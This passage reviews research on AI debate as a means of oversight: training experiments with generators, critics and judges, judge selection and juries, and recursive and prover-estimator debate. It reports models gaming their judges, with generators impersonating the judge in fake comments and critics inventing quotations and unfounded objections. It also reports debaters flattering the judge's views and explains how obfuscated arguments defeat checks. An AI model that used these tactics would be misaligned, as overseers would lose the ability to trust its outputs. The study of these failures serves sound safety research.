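Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The researchers used the answer key to locate each peak. A team without an answer key would not have known when to stop the judge-only run, and its final model's accuracy could have been well below 72.6%.

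To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It uses the numbers of right answers accepted (TP) and rejected (FN), and of wrong answers accepted (FP) and rejected (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is about 0.58. If it later accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, the coefficient falls to about 0.25, even though the judge now accepts 93% of all answers, up from 77%. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and held up much longer under debate.

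The baseline generator learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, to declare problems flawed and to use an authoritative tone. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Anyone who read a few transcripts would have noticed this failure, though it would not have shown up in the reward chart. By contrast, the accepted errors that Wang inspected looked like ordinary worked solutions.

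Late in debate training, the generator didn't use these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. A critic is well placed to expose a fake comment attributed to the judge, so a generator facing a critic has less to gain from writing one.

Some of the improvement may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the size of each update by a factor of four in the debate runs to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. At any given step, the debate generator had therefore been under less pressure to exploit the judge. Slower training would not obviously explain the higher peak, but it could explain part of the delay before any decline. The comparison also uses three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is.

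Several variations show which features mattered:

- Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as RLHF often does, led to faster judge hacking than scoring one at a time.
- Using a fixed critic from outside the training run gave results no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the generator.
- When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and it went back to solving the problems. They think that solving a problem was simply an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer, but they call a prompt a mild test of misalignment.

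### How the critic behaved

The training did not make the critic honest. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned rewards only for rejections, so it eventually almost stopped confirming them. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems.

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer. They were less happy that it used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaws.

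In the early runs, when the critic had no word limit and won almost every time, the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Such limits protect the judge from long, false arguments, but even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error, such as why two valves that look independent would fail in the same cold spell.

The critic became more dishonest when the judge was weaker. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to under 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Allowing the generator to reply raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. An extra reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

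Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could learn to lead the judge to the right verdict. They froze the generator and used the answer key to reward the critic when it succeeded, but it improved slowly. When they instead rewarded the critic for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. It could therefore recognise many errors that it struggled to convince the judge of. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy.

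### Another experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent 2026 experiment in which critics learned to exploit the judge. In a similar design, one model both proposed and criticised solutions to mathematics problems in front of a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to make harsh, unfounded objections. In the longer version of the debate, the critic would first agree with a solution and then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

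The proposer's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones. Right solutions still win three times as often as wrong ones (30% versus 10%), so training still favors them. If the critic is so effective that right and wrong solutions lose equally often, the rewards carry no information about correctness. This may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' early runs.

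Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to task difficulty. In the other experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, a little over 500 words. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and allowed more reasoning, so the generator and critic both still had skills to learn. Once a critic has no more errors to find, it can increase its reward only through rhetoric.

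The word limit is another likely reason. The critic in the other experiment could write several times as much, and Kenton and colleagues' critic also hacked the judge before they restricted it. In both experiments, then, the critic exploited a weak judge when the rules allowed it. The experiments differed in how much the researchers had done to prevent this.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. It had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, logic and formal-proof problems, with 50 critiques of every solution. It then calculated what would happen if each side chose its best from up to 20 attempts.

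On the programming and proof problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic largely corrected this, and choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. The ordinary critic's success seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a fixed critic did not help. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its own test may have applied too little pressure for a better critic to matter. A generator could learn to get past a fixed critic during a long training run, but choosing among 20 solutions gives it little chance to do so.

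### Arguing for what the model believes

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (October 2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues reported debates between four models on moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. To identify which debater was lying, they measured what the models believed instead of relying on an answer key. They asked each model the same question five times and then reworded it, keeping the 145 of 300 questions on which every model's answers stayed consistent.

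All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had given as their own. This supports the hope that deliberate lying is a disadvantage in debate. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare each model's arguments for both positions, it rated the ones against the model's stated position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues mention that people tell more elaborate stories when they lie, but the researchers don't know whether this explains the difference in language models.

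The judge's own opinions may explain both findings. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, regardless of which model argued for it. If the debaters and the judge tend to have similar opinions, a debater defending its own belief will usually be defending the judge's as well, and could then win with a weaker argument.

Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge who disagreed with their position, then let them choose a side. The models often abandoned their own position and took the judge's. A debater that is free to choose its answer may therefore begin by guessing what the judge wants to hear. If both debaters do this when the judge is mistaken, neither will challenge the mistake.

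### Beyond the judge and the answer key

None of these experiments involved debaters far beyond the judge's understanding. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 66% of the problems, while the generator peaked at about 75%. The gap was much wider in one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, where the debaters solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles and the judge solved 12.5%. But each puzzle comes with worked examples, so a judge that could never have found the rule can still check a proposed rule against them. A judge may have no such test for a superhuman argument about chemistry or AI safety.

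Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared several oversight games across different gaps in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. Debate did best for a given gap, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the system became stronger. Past some point, even the best method might fail too often to be useful.

Measuring success is also much harder without an answer key. Carro and colleagues used questions that had none, so they could not say how often their judge was right. In the training experiments, Kenton and colleagues could use the key to see that accuracy fell in the baseline and held up under debate. Without it, they would have seen the judge's reward rise in both cases, though less under debate. They could still have read the transcripts, but they expect persuasive and flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound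 ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

For such questions, Kenton and colleagues propose keeping a more powerful judge out of training and using its verdicts in place of ground truth. This would reveal the errors that only the weaker judge makes. Both judges might still make the same errors, as the small and large judges did when the model in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study learned to praise its own refusals.

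## Training judges and using several of them

In most debate experiments, the researchers changed what the debaters did but not the judge. The second reply to premise 2 (that a capable system can convince the judge of falsehoods) is to make the judge harder to mislead. A developer can pick better judges, train them, or have several vote.

The idea goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which Irving and Askell argued that only experiments on people could show whether people judge well enough. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate would make judges more accurate if they give up a bias once someone points it out, but if they enjoy hearing the bias confirmed, the debaters would learn to confirm it. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability, although Irving and Askell called this just an intuition.

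Their call has had a modest response. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that cognitive science has still had little influence on how companies develop leading AI systems.

### Choosing judges

Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", modelled on the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme. Superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed accurate for years, improved with practice and did better still in teams.

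Selecting good judges requires many test questions with known answers. Suppose 100 candidates each judge 20 debates, and every one of them has a true accuracy of 60%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one will get 17 or more right by luck, and a developer who hired that person would still have a judge with 60% accuracy. Measuring one candidate's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 370 debates. At 11 minutes each, the average length of a session in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, that is nearly 70 hours of work.

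Irving and Askell would prefer to filter candidate judges without using known answers, for example by how often a candidate agrees with other judges. However, that filter favours people who make the same mistakes as everyone else. Irving and Askell accept that researchers would need known answers at least once to test whether a filter works.

A developer might instead choose judges whose general views are sound. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, then asked them about specific claims. Before the debates, the mainstream group was right 64.2% of the time and the sceptics 62.0%, so choosing judges by worldview would have improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. A debate improved each group's accuracy by about seven points.

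In consultancy, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while the sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept that answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to defer to a source that sounded scientific, but the experiment doesn't show why they changed their answers.

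Selecting AI judges is easier because a developer can run thousands of test questions overnight. Stronger judges were fooled less in Wang's experiments, but even the best accepted many wrong answers.

### Practice and instruction

Judges can practise by seeing the right answers after they give their verdicts. Jones and colleagues found that people given this feedback learned to distrust an assistant that was often wrong. But they were learning which assistant to trust, not necessarily how to recognise a false argument. They would come to trust a system that was right about everything except a few important questions, and it could then mislead them on those questions.

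Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with persuasion. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about theoretical computer science before a layperson, who chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate. This helps when judges know they are confused, but a judge who feels sure has no reason to ask.

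People who took a short course in probability still made more accurate forecasts one to two years later. Irving and Askell suggest testing similar courses for debate judges, such as training in how to map an argument.

A developer who had read the transcripts from Kenton and colleagues could add a sentence to an AI judge's prompt telling it to ignore any comment inside a solution that claims to come from the judge. That might stop the impersonation but would do nothing about skipped steps. Written rules can also fail. The larger judge in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study had a rule against such tricks and was still fooled by them.

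General habits, such as checking a claim instead of summarising the dispute, should protect a judge against more tricks than a list of them would. But the text a judge reads can weaken those habits. When Kenton and colleagues used a deliberately weakened judge, its assessments became shorter during training, with or without a critic. Nobody had changed the judge, so the difference must have come from what the debaters wrote.

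### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

A developer can also retrain an AI judge on errors that somebody has found. Each round has four steps:

1. Auditors take a sample of the answers that the judge accepted.
2. They establish which of those answers are wrong, using a source other than the judge.
3. The developer trains the judge on these cases with the correct verdicts attached.
4. The original model resumes training against the new judge.

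Suppose the judge overlooks 20 kinds of error, and each appears in 1 of every 200 ordinary answers. The judge will then wrongly accept 10% of ordinary answers. If auditors find 18 of the 20 kinds and the developer retrains the judge to catch them, the judge will wrongly accept only 1%, and any test on ordinary answers will show a tenfold improvement.

But training also changes the model's answers. The two remaining kinds of error still earn a full reward, so the model will produce them more often, and they may eventually make up most of its wrong answers. The main difficulty with every form of judge training is that it corrects only the errors someone has found, and a capable system searches for the rest. UK AISI raised the same concern about trained debaters.

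The search also makes the remaining errors easier to find. An error that once appeared in one answer in 200 may now appear in half of the answers, so a small sample will contain many examples. Auditors who can recognise the error can correct it in the next round. Repeated retraining could therefore keep a judge ahead of a model on tasks such as arithmetic, where anyone can redo the sum. However, the model will have learned some bad habits between rounds.

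UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that auditors struggle to catch rare errors because it is hard to stay attentive when almost all the work they review is good. An open question in the agenda is whether giving people more time for each verdict would help overall, since they would then produce fewer verdicts to train on.

### Where the corrections come from

The second step fails if nobody can establish the right answer. Auditors can check the valve summary against the appendix, but no table gives the true risk of a major leak at the chemical site. If they ask the judge, or a copy of it, to label the errors, they will miss the errors that the judge cannot recognise. This happened when Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts.

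Irving and Askell note that developers want to use debate where they have no other source of truth, because if they had one, they would train the model on it directly. But without one, developers can't measure whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell propose training and testing judges on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions without known answers.

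Knowledge of one subject often fails to transfer to others, but Irving and Askell thought that skill in weighing arguments might. A developer could test this by training judges on, say, medicine and law, then measuring how well they judge arguments about engineering. Success would be encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence about arguments that no human expert could assess, because all three fields have answers that human experts already know.

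Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), take up the 2019 argument in a broader form. They point out that people's judgements enter at every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. They identify five obstacles to human supervision:

- Judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People's values differ and conflict.
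- People have limited attention and can review only so much.
- People are poor at working out what would have happened otherwise.
- People can't verify work beyond their expertise.

Practice and instruction might reduce bias, and more judges can review more work. The last obstacle matters most for premise 2, and training would remove it only by making the judge an expert, as the engineers who signed the chemical site's risk assessment already were.

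### A test with 507 people

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about scientific developments that few laypeople know well, such as exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

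Each participant chose the statement that seemed true, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then either read a debate or took part in a consultancy before choosing again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
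| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

After the debate, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and four moved the other way. After consultancy, 16 people improved and 18 got worse, yet confidence rose more than after debate. The comparison between the two groups is less certain, because they started ten points apart and, with groups of this size, the nine-point difference at the end could be due to chance.

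Judges still made many errors after the debate. Accuracy among those who began with a false belief about the general topic rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. High confidence was a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time.

The study also shows that ground truth can be hard to obtain. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts in each field check them. They marked as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which seems correct only if "organ" is defined broadly.

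The researchers then sorted 216 of the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the highest figure in the study, but that is a gain of two groups out of 72.

Most of the improvement came from the debate. Before reading it, the same groups would have been right only 43% of the time by simple majority. Carro and colleagues' figures imply that individual judges in the experiments that supplied the voters were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so simple voting added roughly four points. In a separate condition, judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after the debate, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

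Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident judges are right more often. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%. If votes were weighted by confidence, one judge whom a system had made very sure of a falsehood could outvote two doubtful ones.

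### The arithmetic of a jury

Irving and Askell based their hopes for teams partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 65%, the majority is right 72% of the time. A majority of seven such judges would be right 80% of the time.

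When p is below one half, the same formula implies that adding judges makes the panel less accurate. Suppose the judges have an excellent record on ordinary claims, but a persuader can choose which claims to put forward and picks ones on which each judge is right only 45% of the time. A panel of three judges is then right 43% of the time, and a panel of seven is right 39% of the time.

The formula also assumes the judges' errors are independent. If three judges have the same training and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 65% of the time, as often as one judge alone.

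Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this kind of reasoning to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). A recursive debate breaks a dispute into smaller and smaller questions until the judge can decide one. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that a judge's systematic errors could let liars win, so the judge's performance on the worst claims a debater could reach matters, rather than its average performance. They call for research into solutions and suggest diverse juries as one. They expect that enlarging a jury will not help if the jurors share a bias.

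A diverse jury makes a persuader search harder for a false claim that works, but the weaknesses its judges share limit how much harder. Suppose a persuader has a million false claims to choose from, and each judge would accept 5% of them. A single judge would accept 50,000. If the judges make their mistakes independently, a majority of a three-judge jury would accept only about 7,250, and a majority of a seven-judge jury about 190. But if 1% of the claims would mislead every judge, at least 10,000 will work however large the jury is.

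The experiment with 507 people did not test such a search. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters statements to defend, and they say their results therefore describe average cases, not worst cases.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges. When they were not assigned a belief, most of these judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, and a debate rarely helped. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

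The researchers told each judge on a panel what to believe about the general topic. The majority started with the true belief in half of the panels and with the false one in the other half. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate, panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that could be chance. A result near 50% is mostly a consequence of the set-up, because the majority usually kept the belief it had been given. Still, adding four more judges with similarly divided beliefs did not correct the error, which illustrates the point about shared bias.

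The judges then discussed the case. The table shows how often a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer when the panel did not have to agree.

| Panel | Minority judge was right | Minority judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

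In uniform panels, judges who held the correct minority view gave way more often than those who held the wrong one, even though they had been more confident. This is a problem for the hope that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, but the evidence is not firm. In the three-judge panels, the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for confidence. They also suggest that judges assigned a false belief may have held on to it more tightly.

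Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge version from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels had different underlying models, but the researchers also gave them different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Rahman and colleagues had found a benefit from such backgrounds alone. Their AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy when imitating particular people and 69.8% without a persona.

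### When disagreement gives a warning

With a panel instead of a single judge, overseers see how the votes divided as well as the verdict. If three independent judges are each right 65% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 86% of the time and a 2–1 verdict only 65%. Overseers could therefore send the split cases to someone with more time.

The warning depends on how thoroughly the persuader has succeeded. Three independent judges split with probability 3p(1 − p), which gives these results:

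| Each judge is right | Panel splits | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 97% |
| 65% | 68% | 72% |
| 45% | 74% | 43% |
| 10% | 27% | 3% |

If a persuader lowers each judge's accuracy from 65% to 45%, the judges split slightly more often, which a careful overseer might notice. But they split much less often if their accuracy falls to 10%. The panel then agrees exactly as often as one whose members are right 90% of the time, so overseers cannot tell from the rate of agreement which panel they have. Overseers who saw agreement rise from 32% to 73% during training would probably take it for progress.

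The way a developer turns votes into rewards affects how quickly training removes dissent among the judges. Suppose there are three judges. If the reward is the share who vote for an answer, persuading the last doubter raises it from two thirds to one, so training pushes directly towards unanimity. If the reward depends only on which answer wins the majority, a system that already has two secure votes gains almost nothing from the third. Dissent should last longer in that case, although a system whose arguments work on everyone would still remove it as a side effect.

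Discussion among judges can remove the warning that their disagreement provides, even without a persuader. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of one model to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of majority judges, and the panels became less accurate. An overseer who saw only the final verdict would not have known that any judge had disagreed. Recording each judge's vote before the discussion would preserve that information with almost no extra work.

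Votes recorded separately can still depend on a common source. If every engineer who read the chemical site's risk assessment found its assumption about valve failures reasonable, the site would have learned very little from one more engineer's signature.

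## Breaking an argument into claims the judge can check

Every engineer who signed the risk assessment had to judge one long argument as a whole. William_S proposes having the judge rate single steps without seeing the rest, which is a much smaller task. A system could then no longer get a bad step approved by making the other steps eloquent.

### What a judge gains and loses by seeing one step

A persuader has more ways to mislead a judge with a whole argument than with a single step. The persuader can earn trust with true claims before making a false one, hurry past a weak point, or make the judge want the conclusion to be true. It can also make more claims than anyone has time to check, as the AI systems did when they beat champion debaters. A judge who sees one claim and one table row only has to compare them.

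The story debates by Khan and colleagues applied this idea to one kind of claim. Quotations were verified, so the judge didn't have to trust the debater about the wording. But the consultant's quotation from page 41 of the valve study would pass the same test, even though it is misleading.

A judge who sees only one step may also lack the context needed to understand it, so making a claim smaller does not guarantee that people will judge it well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

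### One bad step in a hundred

Suppose a false argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who has time to check only one step, chosen at random, checks the wrong one 1% of the time. If an opponent knows which step is wrong and points to it, the judge checks it every time. If the judge has a 5% chance of mistakenly accepting that step, the false argument succeeds 5% of the time with the opponent's help and about 99% of the time with a random check.

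A judge with more time could rate all 100 steps and would catch the bad one just as often as with the opponent's help. But this takes a hundred times the work and makes the judge more likely to reject sound arguments. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, and these mistakes are independent, an argument with 100 good steps is accepted only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time.

When an opponent narrows the dispute to one step, the overseers can put more effort into checking it. If each check has probability e of passing a false claim, and k checks make their errors independently, the claim passes all of them with probability eᵏ. If e is 20%, three checks reduce the risk to 0.8% and five reduce it to 0.03%.

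Shared errors put a floor under this risk. Suppose a share s of false claims would get past every check for the same reason, such as a mistake in a handbook that all the checkers use. The chance that a false claim passes k checks is then

s + (1 − s) × eᵏ.

If s is 5%, five checks leave a risk of 5.03%, and fifty still leave 5%. Training would also raise s, because it rewards the claims that pass.

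### Letting an opponent choose the step

In recursive debate, an opponent chooses which part of an argument to break down next, as in the prime-counting example. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI tried recursive debate with people in 2019.

The team took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. One debater honestly defended the right answer and another defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

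The first debates, in which people could write whatever they liked, did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. In a debate about icebergs, one debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The other pretended not to understand and asked a question in return.

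The team then gave each round a fixed structure:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debater facing an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

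As a precaution, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

Short claims turned out to be ambiguous, especially on subjects the judge didn't know, and the dishonest debater could change what a claim meant during the debate. In the valve study, a debater might claim that all forty valves passed "the standard test". When the opponent points out the three failures at low temperature, the debater replies that the standard test is the one at 20 °C. If the opponent then objects that the claim doesn't show the valves work in cold weather, the debater insists that the standard test covers all normal conditions.

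The team's remedy is cross-examination. An opponent may question a copy of the debater from just after it made the claim, before it knew how the debate would develop. The opponent asks the copy whether the standard test includes −20 °C. If the copy answers yes, the appendix contradicts it. If it answers no, the debater can't later use the claim to reassure anyone about cold weather. The opponent can also question several copies that can't communicate and show the judge any inconsistency between their answers. The judge can recognise an inconsistency without understanding valves.

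Developers can copy an AI debater exactly, but the human debaters had to approximate this by working in teams of two. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. Cross-examination also extends the theory of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. That result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

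### Mistakes that nobody can find

The 100-step example assumed that the opponent knew which step was bad. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often prevent this by building an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can locate in reasonable time. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false and still not know which step to challenge.

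Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and gives two reasons:

- It has no prime factor below some number X.
- It has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could factor RSA-2048. If the opponent guesses, the debater splits the range again, and the debate ends with a claim that there are no factors in some narrow range. The judge checks this claim and almost always finds it true.

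The honest debater can present a proof that the quick test works, but the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater had to say about the false argument. The judge now has two long arguments, and neither debater has located an error in the other's. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

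Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They found the physics questions more worrying, since they could build obfuscated arguments for all the ones they studied. They chose a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. They then argued for that claim in the same way, and repeated this many times. If the answer is wrong, the resulting argument contains many false assumptions, each of which sounds like something an honest debater would say.

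An opponent who cannot locate the flaw does no better than checking a step at random, which has a 1% chance of finding it in a 100-step argument and a one-in-a-million chance in a million-step argument. The judge could reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects an error, but this would also reject honest arguments. In one honest physics argument, the largest remaining disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such claims to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

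Barnes and Christiano trace part of the problem to the way experts know things. A physicist who has spent years on similar problems may recognise the right answer immediately. Justifying it to a layperson may take a long chain of small steps that the physicist never used, and the physicist's experience may not help find a mistake in it. They conclude that judges can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws.

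### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. One debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and predicts what a person would decide wherever a step calls for human judgement. The other debater either accepts the argument or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

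Any flaw must be in a step that has been spelled out, so an honest opponent can find it by checking the steps one by one. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs computation roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

The drawback is the length of T. An AI writing a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If the AI relied on patterns learned from millions of programs, an explanation in steps that people could follow might be too long to write.

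Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of such a debate the judge needs to read. They treat the disputed computation as a network of m simple operations called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second accepts the result or gives the position of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Reading that position takes log₂(m) bits, and the judge then reads the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is

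log₂(m) + 3 bits.

For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 of which give only the position. For a billion gates, the judge reads about 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the amount the judge reads grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. They also prove that the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input, so a cleverer debate could not reduce the reading much further.

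This is encouraging, because an organisation that needs a verdict on only one step could have several experts spend a week on it. But the theorem assumes that the judge reads that step without error and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which rules out obfuscated arguments. A step in a safety report may also be harder to check than a gate, which has an unambiguous rule, because understanding the step may take a page of context. And because one step decides the whole debate, a single mistake by the judge can make the outcome wrong.

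### Putting a probability on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to recursive debate but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate gives its two AI systems different jobs:

1. The prover states an answer and splits the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
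3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

The final reward depends on the human verdict. Suppose the estimator gave the last claim a 60% probability of being true and the prover called that too low. The prover gains 0.4 if the person judges the claim true and loses 0.6 if the person judges it false. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

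The earlier rounds reward the prover for catching inconsistencies, so the estimator can't safely rate a conclusion unlikely and then rate everything that implies it certain. The stakes rise steeply each round, so an honest prover that finally catches the estimator wins back more than it has lost. At the start, the prover earns a smaller reward based on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

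Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero. Saying 99% is too high also averages to zero. In ordinary recursive debate, the prover would have beaten an honest opponent 99% of the time with the same argument.

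An estimator that doubts every step slightly can also hurt an honest prover. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 correct steps, and the estimator again gives each one a 99% probability of being correct. If it treats the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are correct is only 37%. This casts serious doubt on a true conclusion, but the prover can win very little by challenging any step because each estimate is off by only one percentage point.

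Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. A chain of 100 necessary steps is not stable, but an argument that needs only a majority of five independent pieces of evidence is, because lowering the probability of each piece from 100% to 99% leaves the conclusion at 99.999%.

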